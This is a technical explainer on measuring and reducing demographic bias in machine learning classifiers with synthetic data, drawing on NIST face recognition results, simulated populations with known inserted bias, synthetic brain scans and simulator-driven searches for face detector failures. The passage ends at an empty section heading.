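# Synthetic data as a test and a remedy for bias in machine learning classifiers

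## Classifier bias and the kinds of synthetic data used to study it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort chest X-rays into "disease" and "no disease", online comments into "abusive" and "acceptable", or pairs of face photographs into "same person" and "different people". Most classifiers today are machine learning models, which developers train on many examples instead of writing rules by hand. Each example comes with the right answer, called its label, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels.

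A classifier can do well on average and still fail some groups of people much more often than others. A demographic disparity is a difference between groups in how often a classifier errs, or in what it decides. Researchers use synthetic data to find such disparities and sometimes to reduce them. Synthetic data is generated by a program rather than recorded from real people or events.

### Counting errors by group

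A yes/no classifier can produce a false positive, answering "yes" when the truth is "no", such as flagging a healthy patient as sick, or a false negative, answering "no" when the truth is "yes". Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error across all groups of people, so an auditor calculates each error rate separately for each group. For example, the false positive rate for women over 80 is the share of those without the disease whom the classifier flags as sick.

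Most classifiers produce a score, and whoever runs the system chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In face recognition, the score measures how similar two photographs are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of this technology, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the standard definitions of the two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs of the same person that score below it. For the FMR, the two people in a pair should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since people who differ in all three are easy to tell apart.

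A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. NIST treats the resulting differences in error rates as central to the bias issue. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in groups A and B, with the same spread, but that B's average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold 3.5 standard deviations above A's average falsely matches about 1 in 4,300 of A's pairs. The same threshold is only 3 standard deviations above B's average, so it falsely matches about 1 in 740 of B's pairs, nearly six times A's rate. Raising the threshold by another half a standard deviation lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them to more than seven.

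### How large the differences are

Classifier bias gained wide public attention in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female, not programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The programs made more errors the darker the skin was, according to Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* They also made more errors on women than on men. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018), an early proposal to test face software on computer-generated heads, reports that error rates in this line of work were up to seven times as high for women. IBM improved its software after the results came out.

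In 2019 NIST reported that a majority of the face recognition algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. With cooperative subjects, NIST found small differences in the false non-match rate (FNMR) and "massive" ones in the false match rate (FMR).

Gaps in face recognition error rates between demographic groups are still large. In June 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother gave figures in *Face Recognition* (2026) for a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, using a single threshold for everyone. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. These figures cover only one algorithm, which is not new, and the size of the gap varies a great deal between products. But *NIST FRTE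 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the gaps persist in NIST's latest results even as the ranking of the best algorithms changes.

NIST also tests searches, in which the software compares one photograph with a database, or gallery. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The 200-fold gap is partly due to the gallery, in which NIST had enrolled about 94,000 East Asian women and only 28,000 East European women, giving the software more chances to err on East Asian women. But if false positives rise in proportion to the number of people enrolled, this difference accounts for only a factor of between three and four.

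These figures seem to conflict with what Xiaoming Liu, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told Science News: that the best algorithms reach nearly 99.9% accuracy, and that at this level there is "almost no difference among different groups". Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. A false match rate of 1 in 72 means that the software is right about 98.6% of the time on pairs of different people, and a rate of 1 in 16,000 means that it is right 99.99% of the time. These accuracies look close, but for someone at risk of a false match, the ratio between the error rates matters more.

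The false match rate (FMR) of a comparison matters most in searches, because small rates add up over many comparisons. If the gallery holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an algorithm set to an FMR of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 honest visitors a day would produce about five false alarms. If the FMR for some group were 200 times as high, and everyone on the list belonged to that group, an honest visitor from the group would set off a false alarm about one time in ten.

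Mistakes of this kind have led to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. It also describes how federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, after noting higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

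### Three causes of disparity

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. Training reduces the total error over all the examples, so a group that makes up 2% of them has little effect on the result, and the model may never learn the features that tell its members apart. Many early collections of faces were unbalanced. One widely used set, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was 78% male and 85% White, according to a count that *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* cites. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as one possible reason why a group's similarity scores are higher than those of other groups, which is the shift in the bell curves above. False non-matches often occur because a camera under-exposes dark skin or because nobody adjusted it for a very short or very tall person.

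A classifier can also be biased when the training data has plenty of examples from every group, if a group attribute correlates with the label. For example, if most of the patients with a certain disease in an X-ray archive are men, signs of sex in the image help predict the label. The model may then treat those signs as evidence of disease, missing sick women and flagging healthy men. The correlation may exist only in the dataset because of how it was collected, for example if the images of sick and healthy people were taken in different hospitals.

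The labels may be wrong or reflect prejudice. If doctors have under-diagnosed a disease in one group, or managers have turned down good applicants from another, a model that fits their records will do the same. This is the hardest of the three causes to detect with an ordinary test, because the test labels usually come from the same people, so a classifier that reproduces their prejudice is scored as correct.

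One cause of bias can lead to another. People who build face collections often choose images with a face detector, a program that finds faces in a picture. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* points out that a detector that misses some kinds of faces will leave them out of the next collection, so the next classifier won't be trained on them.

### Why real test sets are weak for small groups

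The obvious way to look for a disparity is to run the classifier on real examples from each group and compare the error rates. The trouble is that the groups of most interest are often tiny. Suppose a hospital has a test set of 1,000 X-rays and women over 80 make up 4% of it. That leaves 40 images. If the classifier gets 4 of them wrong, its measured error rate is 10%, but chance could easily have made it 2 or 7. The usual 95% margin of error for an error rate p on n examples is

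1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which for p = 0.1 and n = 40 comes to about 9 percentage points. The true rate could be anything from about 1% to about 19%, so the test cannot distinguish excellent service from failure in nearly one case in five. With 4,000 images the margin falls to 0.9 points. Because it shrinks with the square root of n, ten times the precision takes a hundred times the images.

Rare errors are even harder to measure. Forty people with one photograph each make 780 pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 16,000, the expected number of false matches among them is 0.05, and even at ten times that rate the most likely count is zero. NIST uses government photographs of hundreds of thousands of people, and even it pools several countries into one region to enlarge its samples. Few others have a collection that large, and gathering one from the internet has its own problems. According to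 Science News, IBM released more than a million annotated faces in response to *Gender Shades* and faced a backlash because it had taken them from Flickr without asking.

*Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* argues that even if a collector balances the number of people with light and dark skin, the two groups of photographs will almost certainly differ in lighting, pose and position. If a classifier then makes more errors on dark-skinned faces, the cause could be the skin tone or the lighting. Lighting is a confounder in this case, an attribute that varies along with the one under study and may be the real cause of the difference. Collecting more photographs in the same way would give a more precise measurement of the difference but would not identify its cause.

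Synthetic data could help with both problems, since a program can generate as many examples as the tester wants and, to a varying degree, vary one attribute while holding the rest fixed. Testing a classifier on 4,000 synthetic X-rays of women over 80 gives its error rate on synthetic X-rays with a margin of under one percentage point, but this reduces the uncertainty about its error rate on real X-rays only if it performs similarly on both.

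### Four kinds of synthetic data

*Synthetic Data in Human Analysis* (Joshi, Grimmer et al., 2022) defines synthetic data as information that algorithms generate to approximate data that could be collected or measured in the real world. It distinguishes fully synthetic examples, which depict no real person, from semi-synthetic ones, such as a photograph of a real person that software has aged. Four methods of generating synthetic data are the most important for work on classifier bias.

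Rendered data starts from a three-dimensional model of a head, body or scene. A graphics program like those used for films and games computes what a camera would see. The tester chooses the pose, lighting and skin independently of one another, and every label is exact because it records one of those choices. The simulated head in *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation*, for instance, has one setting that varies skin tone continuously from light to dark and another for wrinkles.

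A learned generator is a model that is trained on real data and then produces new examples, often to a specification. One of the two dominant designs for images is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The second is shown both real photographs and generated images, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between the two, so the second network gets better at telling real images from synthetic ones while the generator gets better at making images that the second network rates as real. After training, the developers keep only the generator. The lists of numbers it can take as input form its latent space. Moving from one list to a nearby one changes the image gradually, and some directions in the space correspond roughly to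 recognisable attributes such as age.

A diffusion model instead generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, in amounts ranging from slight to nearly total, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a portion of the estimated noise until the picture is clean. Text or a set of labels fed in at each step steers the result, so the tester can ask for "woman, over 80, no disease".

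Either design gives the tester more natural images than most renderers produce, but less control over them. The generator learns the correlations in its training photographs, so a request for an older face may also add glasses or change the lighting. It also has the fewest examples to learn from for groups that are scarce in real data.

Sentence templates do a similar job for text. A researcher writes a sentence with a blank, such as "___ is a doctor", and a program fills the blank with names or with words for different groups. Two sentences that differ only in the name form a counterfactual pair, meaning two examples built to differ in only one attribute. Because the rest of the wording is identical, any difference in the classifier's output must come from the name.

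Simulated tables stand in for records such as loan applications or patient files. A researcher writes rules for how income, illness or repayment depends on group membership and chance, and a program generates thousands of rows from those rules. The researcher therefore controls the population, including how much bias its labels contain.

### Testing and retraining

All four kinds can be used for testing or retraining. In testing, the researcher leaves the classifier unchanged and uses synthetic examples to find out where it fails. In retraining, the researcher uses them to change the classifier, hoping to narrow the gap between groups. Joshi and colleagues describe several ways to retrain. Augmentation adds synthetic examples to the real training set. Another method is pretraining on synthetic data followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on real data. Some developers replace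 the real data altogether, mostly for privacy.

Testing a classifier for bias and retraining it to reduce bias require different things from synthetic data. A test is informative if the differences in error rates between groups match those on real people, even when the absolute rates are off. Retraining can succeed with crude images if the model learns something from them that carries over to real ones, but only a test on real people can show whether it did.

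Testing a classifier for bias with synthetic data and using such data to reduce the bias both depend on the realism gap, which is the difference between synthetic and real data that makes a classifier behave differently on the two. If the gap is wider for some groups than for others, a test can show a disparity that does not exist among real people, or hide one that does.

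## Simulated populations in which the bias is known

The realism gap matters most when testing how a classifier treats real people. Some researchers instead use synthetic data to test whether a method of measuring or repairing bias works. They invent a population, insert a bias of a known kind and size, train a classifier on the resulting data and apply the usual repairs. Because they wrote the rules, they know who was truly qualified or sick, and they can score the classifier against both the truth and the biased records. Nobody can do this with real lending records, where the recorded outcome is the only one available.

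### Building the population

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, generate tables of people from a few equations. Each person belongs to group A (G = 0) or to the disadvantaged group B (G = 1), with equal chances. Each also has resources R, such as a salary, and a number Q from 0 to 3, which might stand for a district of the city. A hidden score S combines them, and the true label Y is "yes" if the score exceeds a cutoff. With the settings of the main experiments, the equations are:

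R = N − h_R × G

S = R − 2Q − h_Y × G + noise

Y = "yes" if S > cutoff

N is a random draw from a lopsided distribution with an average of 6, in which a few people have very high values. The settings h_R and h_Y control historical bias, meaning real inequality that the records describe correctly, such as lower pay for women because of long-standing barriers. If h_R is 3, the average R in group B is 3 instead of 6.

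Measurement bias leaves the people unchanged and distorts the records. The program replaces R, or the label, with a recorded version:

recorded R = R − m_R × G + noise

recorded S = S − m_Y × G + noise

recorded Y = "yes" if recorded S > cutoff

The cutoff is the average recorded score. If m_Y is 3 and there is no noise, everyone in group B, which is half the population, loses 3 points. The average true score is 3, so the cutoff is 1.5. An applicant from group B with R = 6 and Q = 1 has a true score of 4 and a true label of "yes", but a recorded score of 1 and a recorded label of "no". Baumann and colleagues give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient about men's late payments, so that equally creditworthy women end up with worse repayment records.

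To introduce representation bias, the program removes members of group B, either at random or so that mainly those with low R remain. To introduce omitted variable bias, it deletes the R column before training.

Each data set has 100,000 people. Baumann and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines the answers of many decision trees, on two thirds of them and test it on the rest. They then try several repairs. Blinding removes the group column. Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for each group, which is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts. They enforce the last two by setting a separate threshold for each group. Without any inserted bias, the forest is right 86% of the time and accepts 43% of each group, according to the supplement reprinted in Baumann's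 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

### What the classifier and the repairs did

An earlier version of the simulator gives the clearest figures. In *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) combined each of five kinds of inequality in the population with each of five ways of recording it to make 25 data sets. For each one, they trained a plain random forest, a blinded one and one adjusted to demographic parity. The table shows the results for seven of the data sets. The gap is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates in percentage points, and accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match the true label.

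| Inserted bias | Gap: plain | Gap: blinded | Gap: parity | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: blinded | Accuracy: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Historical, on R | 12.6 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| Historical, on the label | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Measurement, on R | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Measurement, on the label | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
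| R omitted | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 62.8 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| R omitted, historical bias on R | 36.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |

Blinding does not correct historical bias on R, because the lower resources of group B are still in the data. Demographic parity closes the gap but lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. In *Bias on Demand*, this loss of accuracy grows with the size of the bias, and the gap in true positive rates widens. Equal opportunity does not lower overall accuracy there, but it widens the gap in precision, the share of accepted people who are truly qualified.

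When the records understate R for group B, blinding widens the gap from 0.8 to 7.4 points, because a classifier without the group column can't learn to correct the understated figures. Leaving out R altogether has little effect on the gap if the groups have equal resources. If they don't, the plain forest uses group membership as a substitute for R, and the gap reaches 36.7 points, almost three times as large as with R included.

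In Baumann's supplement, representation bias created by removing members of group B at random had no effect on the gaps until almost no members were left. In this simulator the same rule links R and Q to the label in both groups, so the classifier can learn everything it needs from group A. A shortage of examples can still cause disparities in a face recogniser if the features that distinguish people vary between groups, because it cannot learn those features from one group alone. In the simulation, large gaps in acceptance and true positive rates appeared when the program kept mainly the members of group B with low R.

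Castelnovo and colleagues did not average their results over repeated simulations, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

### The same data from two causes

The plain forest has the same gap, 11.2 points, in two rows of the table. In the first, the groups actually differ in how often they repay, and imposing demographic parity lowers accuracy by a point. In the second, the groups repay equally often but the records are skewed against group B, and imposing parity raises accuracy by a point. A bank with only its own records could not tell which case it was in. If it scored the repaired classifier on those records, accuracy would appear to fall in both cases.

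This is because, in the simulator's equations, historical bias subtracts a constant from group B's true score, and measurement bias subtracts one from its recorded score. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which builds on this simulator to test a method of modelling bias explicitly, merges the two into one setting because they are mathematically equivalent when they affect the label.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two depends on assumptions about the world. One extreme position, known as "What You See Is What You Get", takes the records as accurate. Another, "We're All Equal", attributes any difference between groups to biased observation. A simulation can show which repair suits each assumption, but choosing between the assumptions requires evidence from outside the data set, such as whether the clerks applied the same deadlines to everybody.

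More elaborate simulators have the same limit, since the researcher still chooses the bias. *Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, 2021) offers data with 18 interacting features and an adjustable level of bias. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equations with an agent-based model, which simulates individuals applying for loans in a process with various systemic biases. It uses this model to examine how repairs change the way a classifier uses each feature.

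### How wrong labels mislead an audit

A hypothetical example shows how corrupted labels affect an evaluation. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. A classifier accepts 400 of the qualified applicants in A, 300 of those in B, and 50 of the unqualified applicants in each group. Its true positive rate is therefore 80% in A and 60% in B, a disparity of 20 percentage points, while its false positive rate is 10% in both.

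Suppose that past managers recorded 30% of the qualified applicants in B (150 people) as unqualified. The auditor has only these records, which list 350 qualified and 650 unqualified applicants in B. The auditor's measurements depend on which 150 people have the wrong label.

| | Group A | Group B, true | Group B, random errors | Group B, errors only on rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
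| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 60% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 22% | 8% |
| Precision | 89% | 86% | 60% | 86% |

If the errors are random, the classifier accepts 60% of the 350 people still recorded as qualified, so the auditor measures the true positive rate correctly. But the classifier also accepts 90 of the 150 mislabelled people, and each counts as a false positive. The measured false positive rate is therefore 140 in 650, or 22%, more than twice the rate in group A. The auditor could conclude that the classifier is too generous to group B when it is too strict.

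The distortion is worse in the last column, where all 150 mislabelled people are among the 200 qualified applicants whom the classifier rejects. The records then list 350 qualified people, of whom the classifier accepts 300. This gives a true positive rate of 86%, so a real shortfall of 20 points looks like an advantage of 6. This case is extreme, but a milder version is likely whenever the classifier learned from the same managers' decisions, because it will tend to reject the kind of people they passed over.

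An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for random errors. Dividing the 210 accepted people with a "qualified" label by 0.7 gives the true 300, which leaves 50 unqualified people among the 350 accepted and a false positive rate of 10%. The same correction gives 429 qualified people among 350 accepted in the last column, which is impossible, so the auditor would at least know that the errors are not random. If the errors followed a milder pattern, the correction would give a wrong but plausible number.

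Measurement bias on the label in *Bias on Demand* is of this second type, because subtracting points changes the labels of people just above the cutoff but not those of the strongest candidates. Most repairs that rely on the recorded label, including equal opportunity, failed when Baumann and colleagues scored them on the true label. A developer with only the records would have judged the repaired classifier fair and accurate. Blinding and demographic parity, which don't use the label to compare the groups, removed the gap. Their success depends on the simulator subtracting the same number of points from everyone in group B. If the records penalised poorer members of B and favoured richer ones, separate thresholds for the two groups would work less well.

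### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Random errors are easier to repair, and *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves how fully they can be repaired. Blum and Stangl assume that each group has a best possible decision rule, and that the true label agrees with it except with probability η, because the available features never determine the outcome completely. The two rules may differ, but they must accept the same share of each group and have the same η, so both groups have the same share of qualified people. Group B makes up a share r of the population. A biased process then changes each positive label in group B to a negative one with probability ν.

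Ordinary training minimizes errors on the recorded labels. Suppose η is 0.1 and ν is 0.5. Of the people in group B whom the best rule accepts, 90% are truly qualified, but only 45% still have a positive label. Rejecting them all therefore produces fewer recorded errors than accepting them, so training yields a classifier that rejects everyone in group B.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because a classifier that rejects everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too. That is a bad bargain as long as

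(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The first term reflects the extra errors in group A from rejecting everybody, and the second reflects the change in errors in group B, which can be negative. If B is a quarter of the population, the example gives 0.6 − 0.025, which is well above zero. A similar inequality rules out accepting everybody. When both inequalities hold, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the corrupted data while satisfying equal opportunity is the best rule for the true data. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population, both hold for every η below one third and every ν below 1, even if some of B's members are also missing from the data. With unlimited data, the repair would therefore work even if 99% of the qualified people in group B had the wrong label.

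Other repairs are less robust:

- Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Mislabelling raises the recorded false positive rate in group B, as in the example above, so the best rule fails this test and training must settle for a worse one.
- Reweighting counts the positive examples from group B more heavily, until their share matches that in group A. This works if positives are only missing or only mislabelled, but the two kinds of corruption can hide each other. Suppose B has 600 unqualified and 200 qualified people, two thirds of the unqualified are missing from the data, and half of the qualified have the wrong label. The data then contains 400 people, 100 of them with a positive label. The share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing.
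- Demographic parity fails when people are missing. If half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified members are absent, a perfect rule accepts a third of the B members in the data and half of the A members.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations when mislabelling is the only bias, but this doesn't follow from their model. Changing labels doesn't remove anyone from the data, so the best rule still accepts the same share of both groups. This is consistent with *Bias on Demand*, where demographic parity succeeded.

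The guarantee depends on the groups having equal shares of qualified people. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere, but point to alleged crimes that are about equally common across groups even though arrest rates differ greatly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions and types of classifier, but still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair on the true data, because the constraint would otherwise exclude it.

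### Bias that training adds

A classifier can also accept a smaller share of a group than the share labelled positive in its training data. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, call this underestimation. They measure it by dividing the share of a group that the classifier accepts by the share with a positive label in the test data. A score below 1 means the classifier accepts fewer members of the group than have positive labels.

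Blanzeisky and Cunningham simulated 5,000 college applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Admission depends on SAT scores and chance, and the disadvantaged group has lower scores on average. They trained seven common types of classifier, repeating each experiment twenty times. Underestimation grew when they added noise to the scores, and when admissions were rare and the disadvantaged group was poorly represented. It also grew with stronger regularisation in the four types where they could control regularisation directly. Regularisation settings keep a model simple so that it does not memorise its examples. All of these conditions push a model towards broad patterns that fit the majority.

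To correct the bias, the researchers added artificial successful applicants from the disadvantaged group. The first method copies admitted applicants from the favoured group and changes their group. The second copies rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group and changes their label to "admitted". Doubling the number of successful disadvantaged applicants was unreliable, with the first method's scores ranging from 0.21 to 3.3 depending on the make-up of the data. When the researchers instead used the training data to choose how many applicants to add, both methods brought the score close to 1 in the case they tested. The first method also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on admitted and rejected applicants, from 60.3% to 62.8%. On two real data sets, about income and reoffending, both methods reduced underestimation, although the first overshot by about 10% on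 the income data.

A score of 1 means only that the classifier matches the recorded labels. In the worked example above, the classifier accepts 350 people in group B and the records list 350 as qualified, so its score is 1. Its score against the true labels is 0.7.

### Known bias in synthetic brain scans

Images are harder to build from equations, but *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach using a tool called SimBA. It deforms an image of an average brain, using patterns of variation learned from 50 real scans. Deforming the whole brain creates a distinct simulated person. A local deformation in the left insular cortex represents a disease, and another elsewhere marks group membership.

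The team generated 2,002 images and put the mark in 70% of those with the disease but only 30% of those without it, so a classifier could use the mark as a shortcut. They made three versions with the same simulated people. In one, the mark was next to the diseased region, in another it was in the opposite half of the brain, and the third had no mark. They trained the same neural network on each version from the same five starting points, so any difference in the results must come from the mark.

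Without the mark, the network detected the disease about equally often in both groups. With the mark next to the diseased region, it detected 94% of cases in the marked group and 74% in the unmarked group. It also wrongly diagnosed disease in 27% of healthy marked images and 8% of healthy unmarked ones. Overall accuracy still rose from 84.8% to 87.7%, because the shortcut also worked on the test images, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the biased classifier. The disparity was smaller when the mark was farther from the diseased region.

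Stanley and colleagues compared three repairs:

- Reweighing gives each training image a weight that cancels the link between mark and disease. A marked image with the disease counts for about 0.7 of an image and a marked one without it for about 1.7. This removed the disparity almost completely, with detection rates of 84% in the marked group and 85% in the other. Accuracy fell to 84.3%, about what the network achieved without a shortcut.
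- Unlearning trains the network until nobody can predict the group from its internal features better than by chance. It succeeded at that, yet with the mark nearby the detection rates were still 93% and 81%. On the images without a mark, it lowered accuracy to 79.3%.
- Separate networks for the two groups left a large disparity. The same disparity appeared in the images without a mark, so its cause was that one group's training images mostly showed the disease and the other's mostly did not.

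The researchers could identify that last cause only because they had a version of the data without the mark. With real scans, they point out, the cause could have been some unrecorded difference between the groups. The unlearning result shows that a network can pass a common test for hidden group information and still treat the groups differently.

SimBA has since become a test bed for other methods. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) studies active learning, in which a program selects the scans that experts should label next. It uses SimBA to create two sets of 312 images each, one weakly biased and one strongly biased.

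Stanley and colleagues tested only one network design, and they don't expect their results to apply directly to models built on real data. Their simulated groups differ by a single added deformation, while real scans contain many overlapping biases, some invisible to people. Reweighing also requires knowing which images contain the deformation. In a hospital archive, the shortcut might come from a scanner or a referral pattern that nobody recorded, and reweighing by sex or ethnicity would then correct for it only to the extent that it coincides with those groups.

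## Searching a face simulator for a classifier's failures

The brain-scan experiments worked because the researchers controlled the training data. An outsider checking a commercial face detector has no such control, because the company usually publishes neither its training photographs nor its model. The outsider can only submit images and read the results. In *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation*, Daniel McDuff, Roger Cheng and Ashish Kapoor proposed to "interrogate and diagnose" such systems with computer-generated heads. A search algorithm chooses each new head based on earlier results, to find failures faster than random testing would.

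### A rendered head and four face detectors

The three researchers built a head and torso in AirSim, a simulator designed for autonomous vehicles, and placed it in a room with windows, overhead lights and spotlights. They varied six settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Skin type | Type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest) on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin |
| Skin age | Smooth to heavily wrinkled |
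| Head pitch (up and down) | −85° to 85° |
| Head yaw (left and right) | −145° to 145° |
| Mouth | Closed to fully open |
| Eyes | Open to fully closed |

The researchers tested the face detectors that Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ offered to other businesses. Each detector returns the position of any face it finds. Every image contained the head, so they recorded a loss of 1 (a miss) if the detector found no face and 0 (a hit) if it found one.

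Ten values for each setting would make a million combinations, too many to render and submit. The researchers therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest values of a function when each trial is expensive. It works in a loop:

1. Choose values for the six settings.
2. Render the image and send it to the detector.
3. Record a hit or a miss.
4. Update a statistical model that predicts the loss for every combination of settings, including those not yet tried.
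5. Use the model to choose the next combination, and repeat.

### How the search chooses the next head

The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For any combination of settings θ, it gives a predicted loss μ and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that prediction. It assumes that similar heads produce similar losses. In the version used here, the correlation between the losses of two heads falls with the distance d between their settings as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ determines how quickly it falls.

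The search then picks the combination with the highest expected improvement (EI), which is the average amount by which a new result should exceed the highest loss so far, b. The standard formula is

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. EI is high where the model predicts a failure or is very uncertain.

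A simplified example shows how these two considerations interact. Suppose the model starts by predicting a loss of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The detector then misses the first head, so the highest loss so far is 1. For another head whose correlation with the first is k, the predicted loss rises to k and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − k²).

| Candidate for the next image | Correlation k | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | EI |
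|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical head | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Fairly similar head | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

The search chooses a head fairly similar to one the classifier has already missed. The classifier would probably miss a near-copy too, but that would add little information, and it would probably detect an unrelated head. No loss can exceed 1, but the Gaussian process gives some probability to higher values, so expected improvement (EI) stays above zero and the search continues after the first miss.

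### What the rendered heads revealed

After 800 samples, Bayesian optimisation had found 724 misses, 44% more than the 503 found by random sampling. The advantage was over 500% for IBM's detector, which missed the fewest heads. This makes sense because when failures are rare, most randomly sampled images don't produce one.

The missed heads tended to have darker skin than the detected ones and, to a lesser extent, older skin. The skew was smallest for IBM. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* attributes this to the company's improvements after *Gender Shades*.

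Many of these misses are weak evidence of how the detector performs in ordinary use. Random sampling produced misses in 63% of images, a rate that would make a detector useless, probably because the poses varied so widely. If the random values were spread evenly over their ranges, only 16% of the heads were within 45° of straight ahead both vertically and horizontally, and 38% were turned more than 90° away from the front. Heads turned that far show little or no face, and a detector is correct to find none on the back of a head.

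The study also used a single avatar, so it tested dark skin on only one set of facial features. The six settings did not include lighting, which may have been a confounder if the room's lights suited pale skin better.

The test also could not detect false alarms, because every image contained a face. A program that reported a face in every picture would have had a perfect score. IBM's detector may therefore have missed few faces because it used a lower threshold, not because it was better at detecting them.

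### Replacing the rendered head with a generator

Making many different heads by hand is slow and expensive. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2019) replaced the renderer with a GAN. Its input was 100 random numbers and a label for one of eight combinations of gender and group (Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian or White). During training, a separate classifier checked whether each generated face matched its label, and the GAN learned to generate faces that passed this check.

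The training set had 2,500 images for each combination, taken from a large collection of celebrity photographs. It contained only 1,367 different people, including 96 South Asian women. The researchers assigned people to groups by nationality, using countries whose populations they considered fairly homogeneous. All the White people came from Australia, and 73% of the images in the Black group showed South Africans. South Africa has a substantial White minority, so some of the group labels may have been wrong.

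To check the generator, McDuff and colleagues asked five online workers to label the gender of 400 generated faces, 50 for each combination of race and gender, and to rate their quality from 0 to 5. For seven images (1.75%), most of the workers chose a different gender from the one requested. The average quality was 3.39 and did not differ significantly between groups or genders. McDuff and colleagues conclude that the generator reliably produced the requested race and gender, but they did not ask the workers about race.

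The new search had to find many different failures instead of returning repeatedly to the same one. It therefore maximised a combined score:

L = (1 − α) × L_c + α × min‖Θ_i − θ‖

L_c is 1 if the classifier makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the distance from the new settings θ to the nearest of 50 earlier examples, Θ_i. The weight α sets the balance between finding errors and exploring. With α at 0.6, an error at a distance of 0.1 from an earlier example scores 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, so it ranks below a correctly classified face at a distance of 1, which scores 0.6.

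McDuff and colleagues found the most errors with α at 0.6. In a separate comparison, Bayesian optimisation found almost 50% more errors than random sampling, but the caption of the graph showing this result gives α as 1. At that value the formula gives errors no weight and rewards only variety. Either the caption is wrong, or the advantage came from exploring more evenly rather than from targeting failures.

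The search also found gender errors at a 16% higher rate among generated faces than among the real photographs used to train the GAN. One reason is that the supply of real photographs of a given kind eventually runs out. More of the generated faces may also be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would raise the rate without revealing any additional weakness in the classifier.

### The IBM and SightEngine results

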